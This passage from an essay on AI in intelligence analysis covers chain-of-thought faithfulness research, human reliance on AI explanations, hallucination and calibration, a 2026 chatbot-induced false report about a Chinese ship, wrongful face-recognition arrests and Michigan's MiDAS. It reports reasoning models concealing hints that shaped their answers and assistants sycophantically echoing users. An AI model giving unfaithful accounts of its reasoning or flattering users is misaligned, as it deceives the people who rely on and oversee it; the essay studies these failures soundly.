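She adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the black box either. This seems too strong. If testers have checked the model's outputs directly, a poor explanation doesn't change their results.

### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This seems like a better explanation than a list of weights because it is in plain language and can run to several pages. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. This definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes it in its instructions to a model.

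One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. These models often acknowledged the hint in fewer than 20 percent of the cases where they had used it. In the other cases, readers would have seen a plausible argument for C that didn't mention the hint.

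Other researchers cut the model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserts errors, and links the influence of the written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. An agency therefore can't measure faithfulness once and assume the result applies to everything the model does.

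Some findings are more favourable. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, although it covered only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The AI evaluation organisation METR argued in a 2025 post that stated reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present a tool that translates the model's internal state into words at each step and looks for the point where the stated reasoning departs from it. They developed it because existing checks reveal little about how unfaithful reasoning arises.

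A model's stated reasoning is more useful as a set of claims to verify than as a record of what the model did, because an unfaithful account can still contain a good argument. If a model writes that only two of 60 earlier images showed 34 aircraft or more, an analyst can count them, and the claim's truth doesn't depend on how the model reached it. But if the model writes that it gave little weight to a source because it seemed unreliable, she can check the source but not whether that was the reason.

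### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation has to help the person who reads it. If it does, a somewhat less accurate model that people understand could lead to better decisions than a more accurate one they don't. Researchers have tested this many times, with mostly disappointing results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone received predictions from functionally identical models, but the number of features varied, and only some participants could see the model's workings. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting what it would do. They were no better at following it when that would have helped. Seeing the workings also made people worse at catching the model's sizeable mistakes, apparently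 because they had too much information to take in. This result is also a problem for Rudin's argument, since people could read these models directly and had no separate explanation to mislead them.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made participants accept the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites this study along with a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

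In one experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that examined photographs and specifications. Explanations made participants follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, as one would expect when most of the advice is right.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. The AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, yet people followed its advice more when they saw agreement. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Outside the laboratory, agreement is often a sign of accuracy, so the participants were applying a sensible habit where it didn't work. Agreement can mislead an analyst in much the same way when two sources share an error.

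An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept advice can help or harm them, depending on how often the advice is right. Suppose it leads people to accept an extra 5 percent of the right advice and an extra 5 percent of the wrong advice. If the system is right 75 percent of the time, they accept 3.75 more right pieces of advice and 1.25 more wrong ones for every 100 it gives. For the launcher detector at its lower threshold, where only 18 of 67 flags were correct, they would accept 1.3 more correct flags and 3.7 more incorrect ones per 100, so an explanation that helps car buyers would make those analysts worse off.

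Experience with AI seems to help people judge its suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. With written explanations, people new to AI switched to the right answer 76.7 percent of the time when the AI was right, and to a wrong one 73.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad. People who had used AI before switched less often in both cases, 51.1 and 36.9 percent of the time. With bar charts instead of written explanations, they switched to a wrong answer more often, 59 percent of the time.

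People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how valuable the explanations are. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated explanations as helpful, but reported using them almost as often when the AI was wrong (48.1 percent) as when it was right (55.5 percent).

Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several kinds of explanation with plain advice and found no benefit from any of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), written explanations produced the highest recovery from AI errors on one task and the lowest on another, where the differences were not statistically significant. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a clear benefit in experiments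 where factory workers and radiologists inspected images with heat maps. A heat map helps an inspector mainly by pointing to evidence she can judge for herself. If it highlights one corner of a circuit board, for example, she can check that corner for a defect.

Studies of working intelligence analysts are rare. Hepenstal and his co-authors gave ten analysts a realistic investigation with an AI system that answered questions in ordinary language, and showed only half of them how the system worked. Those five were better at reasoning about the data and forming hypotheses. With groups this small, the result is only suggestive, and being better at forming hypotheses doesn't necessarily make an analyst better at rejecting wrong outputs.

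### What an analyst needs to be told

In 2021 the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which is partly funded by the UK's security and intelligence agencies, published *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, by Chris Baber, Emily McCormick and Ian Apperly of the University of Birmingham. They base their recommendations on a theory of explanation rather than a survey of what analysts want. They define explanation as the process by which two parties reach and keep common ground about which features of a situation matter and why.

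A feature can matter at three levels, called cluster, belief and policy. At the airfield, full aprons, fuel convoys and cancelled leave might form a cluster because they tend to occur together. A belief gives the reason, for instance that crews are preparing for long flights. A policy connects the belief to an action, such as raising the alert. The report recommends that explanations cover causes, suit the audience's knowledge and goals, let people take part and, where necessary, help them decide what to do.

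Feature attributions mostly identify only the cluster of features behind an output. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) describe a stock-market alert that shows the features behind it but gives the trader no way to question why they count as suspicious. They also warn that a model works from correlations, which its users may mistake for causes.

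Managers and analysts also want to know what would change the answer. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* includes the questions of how the output's explanation would change with different inputs and how to challenge people's interpretations of the outputs. The guide warns that people who get no explanation will substitute their own hunches. A short list of features may not prevent this. According to CREST's *AI and System Developers*, people can find a story for almost any combination of features, particularly if it fits what they already believed. That guide recommends letting analysts alter a feature and see what happens to the output, which gives them some chance of discovering that their story is wrong.

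CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* says analysts should be able to ask a system "why are you telling me that?" and discuss the alternatives and their consequences with it. Language models can now hold something like that conversation. Their replies may be no more faithful than their stated reasoning, but an analyst can use them to find rival accounts she had not considered.

An analyst might not know what an output means even with a perfect explanation of how the model produced it. Baber and colleagues use a training exercise in which a yacht and a van carry boxes, and different items of evidence mention machine parts, electricals and shoeboxes of white powder. Suppose a program scores these items 0.9 for belonging to a single smuggling operation. A complete and faithful explanation shows that it matched the places, the route and the word "boxes", and the analyst can reproduce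 the score by hand. She would still need someone to open the boxes to find out whether "machine parts" is a cover for drugs or an accurate description of somebody else's cargo, since either would have produced the same matches.

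## Language models that write the assessment themselves

A program might give a yacht and a van a score of 0.9 for belonging to the same smuggling operation. The analyst still has to work out what their boxes of "machine parts" contain. A language model given the same evidence might write that the crew is moving drugs disguised as machine parts, which is already an interpretation. The analyst can still reject it, but she first has to notice that the model has made a judgement.

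Missing information is easier to notice in a detector's output because the output is so limited. An analyst who sees "Launcher, 0.83" obviously still needs to find out whose launcher it is and why it is there. A language model could turn the same detection into "The brigade has moved a launcher out of its shelter, probably to prepare for dispersal." The image may support the claim that the object is a launcher, and an earlier image may show that it has moved. The link to the brigade must come from another source and the reason for the move is a guess, but the sentence marks only the reason as uncertain.

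Human analysts write sentences like that too, and their readers rarely see the reasoning behind them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document doesn't come with the rival hypotheses an analyst considered or the source biases she weighed. It argues that AI tools could record each step, making the product a searchable log of the analysis. Someone checking a model's work would certainly benefit from a log of the documents it opened, but less from a log of its stated reasons, which may not be what produced the answer. An analyst who wrote her own report can also usually answer questions about what she considered, while one who asked a model to write it may have considered very little.

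Intelligence agencies already use language models for tasks close to writing assessments. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises large volumes of open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The best-known failure of a language model in this kind of work so far happened in the US military.

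### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

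Their account rests on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. In the passage that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes, four people familiar with the episode described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Ynetnews attributes all of this to four sources, which overstates the support for the claims about boarding and aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

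The episode began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its declared cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

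According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, military officials treated a chatbot's identification of cargo as regular intelligence. They looked more closely only shortly before the operation, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

| Step | Known | Inferred | Check apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the manifest reaches the analyst | What the reporting said about the cargo | That the reporting and the shipper's declaration were accurate | Comparison with the manifest and other shipping records |
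| Chatbot identifies the material | The contents of the documents it used | That the material was for a nuclear weapons programme | A specialist's view of the material and its ordinary uses |
| AI formats the finding | Nothing new | Nothing new | Comparison of each claim with its original source |
| Report circulates | That an analyst had issued it | That someone had verified the identification | A question to the analyst about how she or he identified the cargo |
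| Forces prepare to board | That a report described a nuclear cargo | That the cargo justified risking a clash with China | Independent corroboration before aircraft took off |
| Officials look again | That a chatbot had misidentified the material | Perhaps what the cargo really was | None, but this check came very late |

The last column is partly deduction. CNN's sources did not list the checks people made, and someone may have made one of the checks in that column and still missed the error. We know only that no check stopped the report before the preparations were well advanced.

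The report's formatting may have caused much of the harm, even if the AI copied every word of the finding correctly. Commanders are used to relying on standard reports, and a claim in one looks as though an analyst has already verified it, while the same claim in a chatbot's answer looks like something to verify.

The published account also leaves open what kind of error the chatbot made. It could have misread a product name, invented a detail, or correctly identified a material with both civilian and nuclear uses but chosen the wrong use. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so an outsider can't tell which of these happened.

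CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but says it is unclear whether the analyst used it. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately answer AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

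AFP's article blames the chatbot for the misidentification, while the article's online summary blames the analyst. Both descriptions are fair, since the chatbot produced the identification and the analyst issued it as intelligence. A person took part at every stage, but the published account does not show that anyone judged what the output meant before the report went out.

Even a correct reading of the manifest might not have justified boarding. Suppose, using invented figures, that one ship in 10,000 in the region carries nuclear weapons components, and that the description of this cargo would fit half of the ships that carry them and 1 percent of those that don't. The description multiplies the odds by 50, from 1 to 9,999 to 50 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.5 percent. If earlier intelligence had already narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in 100 carries such components,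 the probability would be about 34 percent. A report stating that the ship "is carrying nuclear components" would read the same in both cases.

One known failure is not enough to estimate an error rate. CNN heard about this case because it nearly led to a confrontation, and nobody outside the government knows how many AI-assisted reports were accurate. One source told CNN that it was not an isolated case, but the published accounts include no count of similar cases.

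### Invented and misread facts

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next piece of text, based on its training and the text so far. It can also search for and read documents, but it writes about them the same way, and nothing in that process guarantees that each sentence matches a document.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models can be expected to make some plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. They calculate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about 20 percent of the birthdays wrong. The contents of a particular container are much the same kind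 of fact, unless the model has a reliable document that records them.

Developers could train models to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

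p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90 percent.

OpenAI's post introducing the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
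| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. Even the more cautious model was wrong on just over half of the questions it answered. The questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates don't apply to everyday work. But the results show that developers can greatly reduce false statements by teaching a model to decline to answer, while losing only a few correct answers.

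The ship analyst's chatbot drew on documents, so tests of how models handle sources are closer to its task. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates for individual tools ranging from 37 to 94 percent.

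In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters rate about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent, and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. An answer can therefore be accurate but cite a source that doesn't support it, which matters to an analyst who plans to rely on the citation.

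Both studies tested consumer products available in 2025, and newer models probably do better. Neither study included classified documents. A model might do better on those because the collection is smaller and more orderly, or worse because the reports are fragmentary and full of code names, so an agency would have to test its own system on its own material. Testing citations is fairly easy because a reader can check whether the source supports the claim, but testing claims about what a foreign government intends is not.

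### Confidence, framing and repetition

A language model generates the phrase "almost certainly" in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so the phrase need not correspond to any measured frequency. The model does calculate probabilities for possible next words, but these depend on how a claim might be worded as well as on whether it is true. A model might split its probability between "Shanghai" and "the port of Shanghai", for example, while assigning very little to any other place.

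A model's probabilities can be well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that after the model's basic training, its probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse in the version people would want to talk to, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and behave as users preferred.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked several models to state their confidence in their answers to the very hard academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The models were usually wrong and usually confident, with calibration errors of more than 70 percent. These results probably overstate the problem, because the researchers had kept questions that leading models failed. But questions that the model gets wrong may also be common in intelligence work, and the analyst cannot identify them in advance.

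Even a calibrated number is useful only if the analyst understands it. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review for the US Department of Energy, found it unclear how analysts interpret a model's statements of uncertainty and proposed interviews to study this. They also cite evidence that people react differently to "I am certain" and "It is uncertain", depending on the speaker's expertise. A chatbot writes in the first person but has no expertise of the usual kind, so a reader may give its "I am certain" too much weight.

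The way a user phrases a question can also change the answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to fit their answers to users' stated opinions. Training was one likely cause, because the people rating answers sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable.

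Nobody has published the question that the ship analyst asked. A nuclear explanation would have been an obvious one to ask about, because the United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Suppose that a model, when asked leading questions, answers "possibly weapons-related" for 90 percent of cargoes that are weapons-related and 60 percent of those that are not. That answer then multiplies the odds that a cargo is weapons-related by only 1.5. It would mostly repeat the analyst's own suspicion, though it might sound like independent confirmation.

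A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses each next word partly at random. Answers can vary even with this randomness turned off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and received 80 different answers. The answers differed because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order of its arithmetic, and so how it rounds the results. After the researchers changed the software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

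An agency that controls the system can therefore make its answers repeatable, which would help an investigator reconstruct an error. Repeatability would not correct a wrong answer, though, and variation between answers is useful if the analyst looks at it. Suppose a chatbot identifies a cargo as nuclear-related in 30 percent of attempts. An analyst who asks ten times and records every answer will probably see that the identification is unstable. An analyst who asks up to five times and stops at the first alarming answer has an 83 percent chance of getting one, assuming the attempts are independent, and her report would mention only that last attempt.

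### Errors over several steps

An AI-assisted report may pass through several steps, such as translating a document, extracting the facts, combining them with other sources, drawing a conclusion and drafting the text. Suppose each step is right 95 percent of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and any error makes the report wrong. A five-step report would then be right 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of the time, and a ten-step report about 60 percent. For a five-step report to be right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

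The report's accuracy also depends on whether the errors in different steps occur together. The report is right 95 percent of the time if they always do, perhaps because one badly scanned document causes every step to fail, but only 75 percent of the time if they never do. An agency that knows only the error rate of each step can therefore conclude only that the whole process is right between 75 and 95 percent of the time.

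A long report has a similar problem even if a model writes it in one step. If it contains 40 claims and each independently has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is about 45 percent. Most of the errors may be trivial, such as a wrong date for a meeting, but an average of 98 percent doesn't ensure that the one claim the commander will act on is right.

The simple calculation does not account for later steps catching earlier errors. A drafter who sees that a "centrifuge part" weighs four tonnes may go back to the source. If a checker catches half the errors after each of the five steps, and corrects them without introducing new ones, the chance of a correct report rises from 77 to 88 percent. This benefit depends on the checker having the original material, because a checker who sees only the previous step's output can find contradictions in it but not plausible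 mistakes.

The second use of AI in the ship case seems to have had this limitation. Putting a finding into standard format doesn't require checking it, and the more faithfully a program does this, the more reliably it will preserve an error. Asking a second model to review the report would help only if that model consulted the evidence and didn't share the first model's mistakes. Two chatbots built on the same underlying model might well misidentify the cargo in the same way.

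### The record of AI forecasters

Forecasting results are the best evidence that language models can make useful judgements about world events. Tournament organisers ask for the probability that something will happen by a certain date, then wait to see whether it does. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

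On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute where lower scores are better, superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier tournaments) scored 0.081 in October 2025, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026. In the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and an AI forecaster won in 2026.

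One objection, which is partly right, is that we can learn little about intelligence analysis from these successes, because the people who write the questions have already made them well-defined. They decide what will count as an attack, which source will settle the matter and when the question closes. A commander who asks what a ship is doing hasn't made those decisions.

A well-defined question can still be hard to answer. To estimate whether a government will fall by December, for example, a forecaster has to weigh rival accounts of what its allies want, which is much of what a political analyst does. ForecastBench generates many of its forecasting questions automatically from regularly updated data, and a language model can propose others. Choosing which question a decision-maker needs answered is harder to automate, because that depends on her options and what she fears.

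An agency could take advantage of this by rewording more of its questions so that somebody can check the answers. For the ship, it might ask how likely inspectors would be to find an internationally controlled nuclear item if they opened the containers. A forecasting system could estimate that probability, and the agency could score the estimate if anyone later opened them. A commander who read "34 percent" would at least know that the cargo was more likely to be something else.

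A good average score would still not justify relying on every forecast without human review. Suppose a forecaster answers 99 questions perfectly and gives a 1 percent chance to an attack that then happens. The average Brier score is 0.0098, far better than the superforecasters' 0.081, even though the forecaster missed the event that mattered most to the people attacked. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident mistake more heavily, but a tournament of ordinary length may not include a surprise attack.

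The winning record also comes from a particular system doing a particular kind of task. Developers design forecasting systems to search for evidence and produce a probability, and they can compare thousands of those probabilities with what happened. The ship analyst asked a chatbot to identify a cargo from fragments of intelligence, then had AI write up the answer. As far as anyone has reported, that answer didn't include a probability. Opponents also have more reason to deceive an intelligence agency than a tournament entrant. The forecasting results make it reasonable to expect that models can help with difficult judgements, but an agency would need a record of how they perform on its own questions before it could skip human judgement.

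### Delegating the judgement

In Martin's account of intelligence as delegation, decision-makers hand over their sense-making as well as their senses. When an analyst asks a chatbot what a cargo is for, the analyst delegates the sense-making a second time. A commander may know the analyst's unit and how good its past reports were, but has no such record for the chatbot and may not know that the analyst used one.

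Other contributors to the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, disagree about where the greater danger lies. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, worries about how digital systems affect analysts' habits. He argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make it harder to reach a deeper understanding or hold off on a conclusion. He attributes this to how the systems work, not to anyone's intention, and says it rarely shows up as an immediate error.

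Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he argues that intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they know it unless they change how they work, and he proposes investments and policy changes to reorganise intelligence work around software. His warning is hard to test but somewhat persuasive. A decision-maker who can get a fluent answer from a commercial chatbot in a minute may not wait two days for an analyst's, and the chatbot's answer would then reach her without professional scrutiny.

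The ship case gives Edmondson's concern more immediate support, although the error was sudden and he describes a slow decline. According to Ynetnews, veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly, and that younger analysts used to the tools may trust them too readily. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to the technology at every level of classification.

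A fast assistant can still alert its users to doubt. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment in which Schaekermann and colleagues tested an assistant that highlighted cases experts would probably disagree on and gave arguments for the competing answers. Experts who used it reviewed significantly more of the contentious cases than those with a conventional assistant. A chatbot designed this way might have told the ship analyst that the material had two plausible uses and what evidence would distinguish them. The analyst would then have had a reason to ask a specialist before writing a report.

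## Scores and matches as grounds for arrest, penalty or attack

In the ship case, a chatbot's answer became a standard intelligence report, which nearly led to a boarding. Police, benefits offices and armed forces have gone further with simpler outputs, such as a face match, a mismatch between two records or a score out of 100. Officials treated these outputs as sufficient reason to jail or fine somebody and, reportedly, to bomb a house, when they could have used them as a reason to investigate.

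### Face recognition and arrest

To search for a face, police upload a picture of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every stored photograph, and returns the closest photographs in order, usually with a similarity score for each. If the suspect is not in the collection, the software will still return photographs of other people, starting with whoever looks most like him, unless the operator has set a minimum score.

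Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, appeared on such a list. In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a young girl away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer who answered the call used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, so the search relied on a grainy image of a partly shadowed face seen at an angle. According to the police report, the software matched the man to Dillon with 93 percent confidence. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

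The 93 percent was probably a similarity score, which is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. The Florida system has held tens of millions of photographs. If only one stranger in a million scored that high, a search of 30 million photographs would return about 30 strangers.

Dillon sued in June 2026, and much of what outsiders know about the investigation comes from his complaint, which gives only his side. The suspect was collecting food ordered in advance, so McDonald's probably had an account name and a payment record, and the manager recognised him as a regular customer. Dillon alleges that police never asked for the records. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that he also accuses the investigating officer of leaving evidence in his favour out of the arrest warrant application. If so, the judge's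 approval added little protection, because a judge who reads only the application can't weigh what an officer omits. Police had time to make these checks, since eight months passed between the match and the arrest.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, after a face search in a bank fraud investigation. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail, according to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. She spent almost four of those months in a Tennessee cell, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). She says she had never been to North Dakota. By March 2026 the Fargo police had acknowledged "a few errors" and promised changes, but had not apologised directly.

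Lipps has since sued the city and a detective. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the match came from Clearview AI software licensed to the neighbouring West Fargo police. The lawsuit alleges that no witness from the banks had identified her and that no record placed her in the state. She also says she lost her home and car while in jail. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition.

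Police may follow a match even when better evidence contradicts it. In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected him of conspiring with staff at the state's motor vehicle department, and arrested him on a sergeant's advice. The officer took the match as certain, so he saw even a valid licence as evidence of a larger fraud. In January 2026 the officer testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none.

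### What police rules require

The Reno police had no policy on face recognition, but many forces do, and the usual rule is that a match is only a lead. Lipps's lawsuit cites policies of West Fargo and North Dakota that forbid officers to rely on a match alone. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy when one of their detectives helped bring about the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

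In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. The judge said the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also held that the detective could not, at this stage, claim qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from lawsuits. The judge did not find that the detective broke the law, and other courts may disagree with the ruling, but it gives officers who fear being sued a reason to follow a rule that their forces have enforced poorly.

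A rule against relying on a match alone does not specify what other evidence an officer needs. A photo line-up is quick but can repeat the software's error. The software picked the suspect because he resembles the culprit, and a witness may choose him for the same reason. Detroit accepted this point in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested four years earlier. Its officers may no longer arrest someone on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up, without independent evidence.

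Work records, payment data and phone locations are much better corroboration because they don't depend on what anyone's face looks like. Evidence of this kind cleared Dillon and Osorio after their arrests, and in Dillon's case at least, it had existed for months before the arrest.

Dillon is one of at least 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match. The ACLU of Georgia lists cases from Detroit, New York, Phoenix and Orlando, among other places. Fifteen is a minimum, since a person who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never learn that a software match led police to him. The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody has published how many searches American police run or how many lead them to the right person. The technology may well be useful for generating leads, but these officers skipped checks that would have taken only hours,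 and people lost months of their lives as a result.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A state can make the same mistake without machine learning. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide that benefit claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS applied rules that people had written and did not learn from examples, so its failure is hard to blame on a model that nobody could read.

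MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed sum. A mismatch is good evidence that one of the two records is wrong, but fraud also requires intent, and the mismatch could equally come from an employer's typing error or a confusing form. MiDAS therefore reported fraud when it had detected only a mismatch, and no one checked the finding before MiDAS issued it.

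Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found 93 percent wrong. According to Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS ran without human backup. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor separately put the error rate at 92 percent, because only 8 percent of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud. The auditor's figure is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, since innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. The 93 and 92 percent figures are shares of fraud findings, so the false alarm rate among all honest claimants may have been far lower.

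Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum that a wider review in 2017 found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings by the agency were wrong, compared with 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. Human involvement may have greatly reduced errors, although staff may also have received a different mix of cases. Even the findings with human involvement were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

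The state had strong financial reasons to automate. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Michigan agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. It also chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan. Automation that was supposed to save money became expensive for the state, and far more so for the claimants who had lost wages and tax refunds in the meantime.

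### Lavender

The evidence about military targeting is much thinner, and the parties dispute most of it. In April 2024 six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members, much as SKYNET learned from known couriers. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 people.

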